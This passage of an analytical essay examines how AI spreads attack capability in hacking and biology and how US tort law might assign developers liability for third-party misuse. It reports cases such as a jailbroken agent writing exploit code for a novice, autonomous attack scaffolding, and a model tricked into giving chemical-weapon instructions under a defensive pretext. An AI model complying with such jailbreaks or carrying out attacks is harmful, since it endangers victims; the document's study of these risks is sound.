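|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Three steps | 7.3 | 100 |
| Six steps, with AI raising weak actors to 90% on five of them | 5.3 | 5,900 |
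| The same, but weak actors have a one-in-a-million chance at the sixth step | 5.3 | 0.06 |

AI that helps weak actors with five out of six steps could therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on which step is left.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in biology is nearly impossible. Whether a new organism spreads depends far more on the bodies and environments it enters than on its own genes, so nobody can calculate it in advance. A developer would have to test it under nearly real conditions, which Montague considers tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Better AI would not help, because the necessary data do not exist. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could make a new agent capable of a global catastrophe.

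Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, saying they found that weak actors pose most of the danger. Their summary reports that result only for short chains, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Montague's multipliers are also judgements rather than measurements. The argument covers only new agents that could spread around the world, and an attacker who would settle for less faces an easier chain.

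### The barriers that AI lowers

What makes a step hard is usually some mixture of six barriers, and AI affects them very differently in computing and in biology.

| Barrier | Breaking into a website | Making a dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | AI supplies most of it | AI supplies a good deal of it |
| Practical skill | An AI agent can do the work itself | AI can advise, but a person has to do the work |
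| Materials | A computer and an internet connection | AI cannot supply them |
| Money | About $50 per break-in in the Cairn case | AI may save on advice, but not on a laboratory |
| Time | The agent works unattended | AI shortens the planning more than the laboratory work |
| Accomplices | One person can do much of a team's work | A lone attacker may need fewer advisers |

AI is so good at providing knowledge that it is easy to miss the difference between knowledge and practical skill. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model that they used to screen out toxic drugs and made it look for toxic molecules instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. But as an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes, nobody had shown that a chemist could make them or that they would be stable. Drug companies use the same method and find few compounds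 worth developing among millions.

The need for accomplices also protects the public. Each recruit may refuse, talk carelessly or go to the police. If each one has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, a plot that needs ten recruits has only a 35% chance of staying secret. An attacker who replaces all ten with software avoids that risk, though the company that runs the software may notice something.

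### Break-ins with and without skill

A South Korean case provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In October 2026 police announced the arrest of seven people over break-ins at about 90 hospitals, universities, businesses and other organisations in 13 months. According to the Taiwanese news report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), the alleged ringleader began using an AI coding agent at the end of August, along with Artex, a system that autonomously runs the simulated attacks companies normally hire experts to carry out. He broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days. That leaves about 30 break-ins for the previous year, so the pace rose from two or three a month to about 40 a month.

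Police said that attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking group. But they also suspect six accomplices, so the case doesn't quite show that one person can now do it alone. The ringleader also wasn't a beginner. He had studied art and sport and picked up hacking from YouTube videos and blogs, but The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he had also run mock attacks for a security company. AI probably saved him time and labour more than it supplied skills he lacked.

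Other attackers started with much less. A 15-year-old in Japan faces charges over an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks that deleted more than 46,000 accounts. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that he allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the software. In November 2026 the security firm SOCRadar published a reconstruction of a campaign against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* describes how a French speaker with almost no technical skill typed 1,801 instructions in misspelled everyday French over nine days. A jailbroken agent, one whose safety training the user had bypassed, wrote the programs that found weaknesses, exploited them and copied out the data.

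SOCRadar learned of this campaign because the hacker left his orders and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server. The novice who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex also made serious mistakes in his work, Fadilpašić reports. Researchers find careless attackers more easily than careful ones, so the published cases may exaggerate the share of attacks that come from beginners. They may also miss the beginners who asked their model how to cover their tracks.

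*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation should have been stronger if AI mainly helped people who were already experts.

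This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the number of capable actors. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools. The score counts potential as well as actual damage, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Most of the users turned to the model for preparation. About 69% had it help develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

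Guru and colleagues expect that attackers will increasingly differ in their scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out successive stages of an attack without a person. People who lack the skill to build good scaffolding can still download it. Cairn was free to download, and Artex turned up again in attacks on at least five South Korean lenders in autumn 2026. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the attacker had combined Artex with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and xAI. One skilled programmer can therefore make many unskilled people capable of attacks, possibly without meeting any of them.

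Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute show how much of the work a model can do without a skilled user. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, on a simulated company network. In three of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps needed to take over the network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the model might have done worse against a well-guarded company.

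Security companies mostly agree that the attacks themselves are familiar. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper & harder to spot* that ReliaQuest found AI was making known tactics faster and cheaper rather than creating new ones. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and describes a criminal who used AI agents to quickly develop ways past security software, work that would have taken a human programmer weeks.

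When enough people gain access to a familiar attack, the number of victims can rise as much as it would with a new one. In The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier counts a capability as new if it was previously impossible or limited to a few well-resourced actors, and would leave "mere intensifications of familiar problems" to existing law. By that test, a rise from 2,000 capable people to two million is an intensification if the attack was never limited to a well-resourced few, but it could still overwhelm the rules that worked for 2,000.

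The change also makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Investigators used to infer from a sophisticated attack that a government or an experienced gang was probably behind it. According to a threat report quoted by CyberScoop, "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The report's examples include a suspected state spy and a political activist who used stolen access to a model. Both ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

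### Biology and tacit knowledge

In biology, a chatbot cannot do the laboratory work for the user. Several trials have compared people who had help from a model with people who had only the internet. The results depend a good deal on whether participants had to write a plan or carry one out.

Newer models do seem to help with planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation had small teams plan an attack with or without a model. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans. A year later, Anthropic ran a planning trial for the system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) of Claude Opus 4. Participants who used a version without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small and the two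 trials differed in design, so the improvement between them is hard to measure.

In laboratory work, however, it is unclear whether models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. About 5% of those with access to models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference well within what chance could produce. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6.

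The trial found no clear benefit, but it could not exclude a large one, because only about nine people finished the series. It also tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so a trial with those of late 2026 might come out differently. Frazier's statement that AI could let people without much scientific training develop bioweapons goes beyond what this evidence supports.

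The poor results in the lab fit an older argument that having written instructions doesn't mean someone can carry them out, because the work also takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that laboratory work resembles a trade that people have historically learned through something like an apprenticeship.

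The history of biological weapons supports Endy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and its own laboratories, but after years of effort it still struggled to deliver biological weapons effectively. The Combating Terrorism Center cites an estimate that no more than eight states ran biological weapons programmes at any one time between 1915 and 2015. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of a book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes spent enormous sums and achieved little of military value. Secrecy contributed to this, because managers had to take their subordinates' results on trust.

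People have also been predicting garage bioweapons for a long time. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) treats the danger from do-it-yourself biology as one of several myths, and traces the myth to a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". Equipment has since become much cheaper. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that a home genetic engineering kit now costs less than $2,000, but that amateurs lack the tacit knowledge to pose a serious threat. If money and published information had been the main barriers, the fall in prices should have increased the threat from amateurs more than it has.

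Tacit knowledge is not necessarily a permanent barrier. A model that can suggest what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph can do part of an instructor's job. Attackers also don't need skills they can hire someone else to provide. For this reason, Sandberg and Nelson warn that the difficult steps must not be easy to bypass.

AI may matter sooner for people who already work in laboratories. The Combating Terrorism Center expects the greatest new risks to come from knowledgeable insiders, irresponsible experimenters and state-backed groups. Such people have practical skill and often materials, and may lack only some specialised knowledge, which models are best at supplying. If so, the set of actors capable of a biological attack would grow from a small number of specialists to a larger number of trained biologists, but would still exclude most people.

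### How quickly a capability spreads

A dangerous AI capability adds relatively few people to the set of capable actors while one company controls it and monitors how customers use it. How long that lasts depends on how fast the price falls and other developers catch up.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. If the Cairn hacker's $5,000 went entirely on running models, then at the 13-fold rate the same campaign would cost less than $400 a year later and about $30 after two years.

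For website break-ins, though, most people could already afford $50 a victim, so a further fall in price increases the number of attempts per attacker more than the number of attackers. Lower prices matter more for attacks that still require running an expensive model for a long time, which today are open mainly to states and rich gangs.

Other developers are also catching up quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and the gap is still a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the leading open-weight model on an index of overall ability. Training a model to a given standard has also been getting cheaper, so more organisations can do it.

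The gap between the release of a closed model and that of an equally able open-weight model matters because much of the protection around a closed model disappears with open weights. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that some developers release models without any. A new closed model makes attackers capable only if they can evade its developer's monitoring, whereas the open-weight model does so for anyone who can rent enough computing power to run it. If the gap is six months, defenders have roughly that long to repair the weaknesses that the closed model can find.

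General benchmarks are only a rough guide to this gap. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which may delay a particular harmful ability longer than the overall gap would suggest. Nobody has measured the gap for every kind of harm. Still, it is much shorter than the years a new regulation or a lawsuit with appeals can take.

### Attempts, harm and defence

When more people can cause serious harm, there should be more attempts, but it is less clear how much more harm will result. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new AI capability to damage into stages. After the capability spreads, someone has to use it harmfully, that use has to cause some initial harm, and that harm has to lead to wider damage. A criminal may send a convincing fraudulent email that nobody opens, or steal a file that turns out to be worthless. People can intervene at each stage,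 so attempts could increase tenfold while damage doubled.

In the Cairn case, the agents got into roughly one in twelve of the sites they tried. *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surge* reports that in another campaign, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, attributed the attacker's success to exposed management pages, weak passwords and logins that needed only one proof of identity.

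Sotos counts an actor as capable only if it could succeed against the defences that exist, so good defences shrink the set of capable actors. A company that requires a second proof of identity at login may put itself out of reach of most beginners. The set can therefore grow for small shops and town halls while it shrinks for well-run banks, even though everyone faces the same AI models.

Defenders can use these models too, and have some advantages over attackers. They can inspect their own source code, run tests openly and pay for the best closed models without hiding from the developer. Guru and colleagues describe a programme through which Anthropic lets verified security workers continue using its models for tasks that it blocks for others. But once a weakness is found, somebody has to write the repair and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine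 that was missed. Large technology companies can make these repairs within days, but a family business with an old online shop may never make them.

The delay is worse in biology. Sotos lists what defenders would have to do before an outbreak took hold: detect the attack, identify the agent, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it cannot do much to shorten manufacturing and delivery. Montague is more hopeful because biotechnology also strengthens defenders at the later steps of the chain. Both could be right if AI helps defenders most against diseases that doctors recognise early.

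There is reasonable evidence that harm from computer crime has risen in particular cases. The Korea Times reports that the South Korean group demanded 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 victims. It also took 8.2 million records, and the people whose records were taken cannot get their privacy back. These cases do not show how total harm has changed, because some of the victims had such weak security that another criminal might have robbed them anyway. To measure that change, researchers would need to compare total losses with what they would have been without AI, but victims often do not disclose break-ins.

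Existing law can also hold defenders back. South Korea requires financial companies to separate their internal networks from the internet, which was a sensible precaution when the main danger was outside intruders. But the rule also makes it harder for banks to use AI systems that run on outside servers. Lee reports that after the attacks on the five lenders, the financial authorities began to consider relaxing the rule so that banks could strengthen their defences with AI.

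## Liability when harm comes through a third party's misuse

Someone who suffers a loss in an AI-assisted attack can sue for compensation under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Most tort law is common law, so courts can apply it to a new technology without waiting for a legislature. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern most of the dangers of frontier AI in the United States until legislatures impose serious safety rules that apply before harm occurs.

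### Why suing the attacker usually fails

Victims of a computer attack often cannot identify the attacker, who is the obvious person to sue. An attacker they do identify may live in a country whose courts will not help. Even a victim who wins may collect nothing, because many attackers are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out how this weakens deterrence in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who might injure others will spend on care only up to the expected loss that they would bear themselves, and they cannot lose more than they own. If a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a harm H by Δp, someone with wealth w has a financial reason to take it only if

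c ≤ Δp × min(H, w).

Suppose a $1,000 precaution would remove a 0.01% chance of $10 billion in harm. It would save society $1 million in expectation. But if the person who could take it owns $100,000, it would save them only $10 in expected damages, because they can't pay more than they own. The threat of damages would justify the precaution only for someone worth at least $10 million, and only if victims were sure to find and sue them. If victims had a 1% chance of doing so, the person with $100,000 would save only ten cents.

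The example fits careless people further back in the chain, such as a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishes the result, better than it fits a deliberate attacker, who is not looking for precautions to take. When causing $10 billion in damage required a chemical plant or an oil tanker, the people who could do it generally owned assets that a court could seize. Court-awarded damages work much less well once people with a laptop and modest savings can contribute to harm on that scale.

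Victims therefore look for a defendant with money, and the developer of the model is often the richest one available.

### Duty and breach

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a hypothetical case of this kind. A company releases a general-purpose AI system without carefully testing how people might misuse it or giving it reasonably effective safeguards. Within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars' worth of damage, and could not have done so without the system. Suppose the worm shuts down the refrigeration in a warehouse and $3 million worth of food spoils.

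The warehouse company could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach was a factual cause of the loss, that the connection was close enough to count legally (proximate cause), and that the loss is of a kind for which courts award damages.

The judge decides whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must usually take reasonable care towards the people it endangers, including strangers, but judges make exceptions where they think liability would do more harm than good. Ramakrishnan recounts rulings that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, although some unlicensed customers will predictably crash. But the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation that keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing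 it and using it to kill. Like a car, a general-purpose model has mostly innocent uses, but the harm it could do if misused may be closer to that of anthrax.

Judges may be less willing to recognise a duty when more people are capable of serious harm, even though that is also what makes the duty useful. If anyone might misuse the model, the duty would extend to everyone a user might hurt, and judges are wary of duties that wide. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that workers who caught Covid on the job would foreseeably infect their families, but it ruled that employers owed the families no duty, largely because so many claims would burden businesses and courts.

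A jury usually decides breach, meaning whether the developer failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand reduced the test to a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. P rises when more people are capable of serious harm, which is why screening customers became worth its cost in the earlier example with two million people. Juries also look at what other companies do. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including ways in which a model might make weapons easier to develop. A jury could count a developer's failure to run such tests against it.

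But the spread of AI can also weaken the case for a precaution, because criminals blocked by a safeguard on one model may switch to another. In the screening example, $1 million a year stopped 1,000 break-ins costing $50,000 each. If 900 of those criminals would have used a rival's program instead, screening prevents only 100 break-ins and saves $5 million, which is still five times its cost. If 990 would have switched, it saves $500,000, half its cost. Each developer could then argue that it was reasonable not to screen, even though together they could have prevented nearly all of the break-ins.

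### Factual cause

The warehouse must also show that it would not have suffered the loss if the developer had taken proper care. Proving that the criminal used the model isn't enough. If the developer's fault was too little testing, the warehouse has to show that more testing would have led to a safeguard that would have stopped this criminal. The developer can reply that the criminal would have switched to another model.

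Before that, the warehouse has to discover which model the criminal used, if any. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of bank password theft may never learn that AI was involved. A closed model usually leaves records on its developer's servers, but the developer has none if the criminal ran an open-weight model on their own machine.

Courts have sometimes relaxed these requirements when they would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard a claim by a woman who could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills of the drug DES that her mother took in pregnancy. The court allowed such plaintiffs to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That solution suited pills made to the same formula, but it would be harder to justify for AI models, which differ in how readily they help criminals.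 It would also make developers pay for attacks in which the attacker may have used no AI.

Ramakrishnan puts more weight on a 1998 decision by Judge Guido Calabresi. Under that decision, a jury may infer that negligent conduct caused an accident if the conduct was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. This would help the warehouse show that a safeguard against writing worms would have made a difference, but it wouldn't help identify the model.

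### Foreseeability and the criminal's choice

Proximate cause is the hardest part of a misuse case because a criminal's decision to attack comes between the developer's carelessness and the spoiled food. Judges once commonly treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable. The crime is also no excuse if its likelihood is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a hotel fits no locks and a burglar robs a guest.

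Developers will find it awkward to call misuse unforeseeable when they keep publishing warnings about it. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats. But foreseeability is flexible. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that the two sides will describe the same event differently, with the plaintiff describing the risk in general terms and the defendant emphasizing the unusual chain of events. Judges also sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

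After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the makers of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that the makers could not have foreseen the crime. The court applied the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, which says a crime may be foreseeable if a "recognizable percentage" of people would give in to the temptation to commit it. The judges reasoned that few people could carry out such an attack because a fertiliser bomb was so difficult to make.

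If an AI model could guide a novice through the difficult parts, that reason would disappear. The test would still work poorly for rare but terrible crimes, because it depends on percentages. If each of a million capable people has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, an attack that year is more likely than not, as the earlier table showed, but one in a million is hardly a recognisable percentage. The court added that a small fringe group would not satisfy the test even if everyone knew such groups existed. A court that followed this reasoning could therefore find an attack unforeseeable however many people became capable of it, as long as nearly all of them were harmless.

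Judges in some states also consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and may dismiss a case before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that these judges treat broad categories of harm as foreseeable at that stage, including physical injury through the misalignment, malfunction or misuse of an autonomous agent. They would keep detailed, case-by-case inquiries for breach and proximate cause, so that developers did not have to pay for freak accidents. Abungu argues that this is fair because agents are opaque and unpredictable largely as a result of their developers' design choices.

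That justification fits malfunctions better than misuse, since a model's design does not explain why a criminal decided to attack someone. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the warehouse. It also does not change the stage at which a defendant can most easily blame the criminal. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed changing that stage so that developers are liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the particular harm. The fertiliser case might then have been decided differently.

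### Damages and the criminal's share

Courts routinely award compensation for property damage, which includes spoiled food. If the criminal had instead copied customer records or emptied an account, the warehouse might get nothing from the developer, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. Much of the AI-assisted crime on record so far is data theft and extortion, so many victims would face this obstacle even if they could prove everything else.

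A jury may also divide responsibility, for example by assigning 90% to the criminal and 10% to the developer. In a state with joint and several liability, the warehouse can collect the whole $3 million from the developer, which may then try to recover $2.7 million from the criminal. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the warehouse gets $300,000 from the developer and has to pursue the criminal for the rest. The Restatement recommends that a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from a deliberate wrong should be liable for the wrongdoer's share too. But state legislatures have often limited joint liability, and those limits matter more as attackers become poorer and harder to find.

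When a catastrophe kills thousands of people, judges sometimes limit liability on the ground that it would be enormous or impossible to estimate. Even if they don't, the developer can pay only what it has.

### Other rules, and open and closed models

A victim may be able to avoid proving negligence by relying on product liability, strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, or vicarious liability for what someone else did. Much of Ramakrishnan's analysis shows that each works differently for closed and open-weight models.

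| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Covers testing, release, security against theft, and monitoring of users | Covers testing and the decision to release, but the developer has no usage records to help prove cause |
| Product liability | Covers design defects if the court counts the model as a product; a poor fit for mistakes by human monitors | May not apply if the developer had no commercial motive for the release |
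| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Courts seldom apply it to suppliers, though a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be more exposed | Less likely still, because the model has left the developer's possession |
| Vicarious liability | Requires a court to treat the model as the developer's agent, although it was following a criminal's orders | Does not apply once the model is in someone else's hands |

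Product liability grew out of claims by consumers, so it is an awkward fit for people who never used the product. In some states a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The court in the fertiliser case rejected the victims' product claim partly because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. A model that writes an effective computer worm might pass the same test. The warehouse's claim has a better chance under the risk-benefit test that other states use. But the developer's mistake may lie outside the design, for example if it sold access to an obviously suspicious customer or its staff ignored an alert.

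Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts generally apply the rule to people who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it. The current Restatement also excludes activities in common use. If highly capable models spread and many organisations learn to make them, developing one will stop looking abnormal, and the case for strict liability will weaken as dangerous capabilities become more common.

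Some scholars would make developers vicariously liable, as employers are for their employees, when their models do something that would be wrongful if a human did it. Ramakrishnan gives an example of why this works poorly for misuse. A user who wants to make a chemical weapon gets instructions from a model by convincing it that they are for defending against one. If the model was as careful as a reasonable person would have been in its position, it did nothing wrongful for which the developer could be vicariously liable, even if the developer had failed to monitor its users.

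Releasing the weights therefore lowers a developer's exposure under every rule in the table, even though it makes safeguards easier to remove. One advantage of negligence here is that a jury can treat the decision to release the weights as careless in itself, which gives the developer a reason not to release them just to avoid leaving evidence. Under strict liability, the developer's reasons for releasing the weights don't matter, but the victim still has to trace the attack to the model.

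### The dispute over strict liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of liability for frontier developers. One reason is that it already covers almost everything a developer might do carelessly, including storing a model or using it internally. Another is that it can take account of a model's benefits to people who never pay the developer for them.

Under general strict liability, a developer would have to pay if a novice used programming skills learned from its model to rob somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would therefore have a reason to make the model a worse programming teacher for everyone. Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits of AI with grants, tax credits or prizes. But as Ramakrishnan points out, even a generously subsidised developer would lose money each time it let the model help with code that someone might misuse, and no government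 could subsidise each helpful answer separately.

Limiting strict liability to highly dangerous capabilities would avoid most of this problem. Ramakrishnan objects that the line would be hard to draw. The ability to carry out an entire attack on a power grid autonomously presumably qualifies, but the ability to find weaknesses in complicated code may or may not, and that skill also helps protect the grid. This is a real difficulty, but legislators often draw arbitrary lines, and a statute could list a few capabilities without settling every borderline case.

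Weil mainly argues that negligence covers how carefully a developer acts, but not whether it should act at all. If current science offers no way to prevent some dangerous behaviour in a model, a court cannot say which precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can and do find it careless to go ahead. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid remarked that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

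These examples support Ramakrishnan's argument less well in misuse cases. Nobody should take the drug, but nearly everyone can use a general-purpose model safely, so a jury will seldom conclude that releasing the model was careless. If the developer took reasonable precautions and a stranger got past them, the victim bears the loss. Strict liability would move that loss to the developer. Whether the law should do so depends largely on how much useful help developers would withdraw in response, which nobody has measured.

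### Harm larger than the developer

Shavell's wealth cap applies to rich companies too if the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
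|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. A negligence rule can improve on this, because a developer that takes reasonable care pays no damages. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it costs the developer $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic programme, including liability.

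Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On these figures, damages alone could not do that, because the developer would be spending $200 million to reduce an expected loss that is only $100 million with no safety programme.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages against AI developers for risking a catastrophe too large for them to pay for. A court would add these damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, and the incident shows that the developer was also running the larger risk. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

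Suppose the same developer takes a 0.01% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 million, of which the developer would bear only $500,000. If the same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident that reveals the danger, punitive damages of $195 million for that incident would make up the missing $19.5 million in expected liability. If the chance of the smaller incident is only 0.1%, the punitive damages would have to be $19.5 billion, which the developer cannot pay either. The method therefore works only when a smaller incident is likely enough that the developer can pay the required damages. Small AI-assisted break-ins might increase before larger attacks on infrastructure, but an engineered pandemic might come without any such warning.

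Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would increase the money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safety measures. But insurers need to estimate how likely harm is. Ramakrishnan notes that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that the risk is hard to insure, and that this problem has made courts reluctant to hold parts manufacturers liable for other companies' products. A government also could not make anonymous attackers buy insurance, and even if they had it, liability policies generally exclude deliberate harm.

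### Proof, and reasons not to look

Even a victim with a good case may struggle to prove that a developer was careless. Most of the experts work for the developers or used to, and outside testing groups depend on the developers for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury could find a developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness if its model behaved in a clearly flawed way. This resembles an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without negligence.

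His main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or endorse a user's violent delusions. Whether the doctrine would help victims of misuse depends on how courts define a malfunction. One suggested definition is behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it. An agent that broke into the warehouse's network on a criminal's orders might meet that definition, but a model that taught the criminal to program would not. To apply the definition to the agent, courts would have to decide how to treat something that has no intentions in the legal sense.

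Liability also discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. An internal study that reveals a risk may help a future plaintiff prove causation, and may support punitive damages by showing that the company knew. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive to remain ignorant, but Ramakrishnan argues that the problem is worse for AI because society depends on a few companies to investigate risks that nobody yet understands. Strict liability would not solve this problem, since evidence of causation would hurt the company just as much. The punitive damages Weil proposes could make it worse, because the award would depend on how large a risk the evidence revealed.

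Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for harms, disclose them or hire independent auditors. He doubts this would be enough and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs. He has changed his mind since a 2024 newspaper article, in which he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging.

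### What the courts have decided

No court has yet finally decided whether a frontier developer is liable for a third party's misuse of its model. The best-known ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned harm to a user. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds on 21 May 2025.

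Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". According to the Free Speech Center, she still let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Futurism reports that she also allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies and Google to proceed but dismissed a claim for deliberately causing emotional distress. For the liability claims, she treated the app as a product only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. That limit could matter a great deal in a misuse case, because a developer might argue that instructions for an attack are ideas.

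The ruling carries limited weight. It came at an early stage, other courts need not follow it, and no appeal court will review it because the companies settled this case and four related ones in January 2026. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called the judge's free-speech analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the internet-law blogger Eric Goldman, warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

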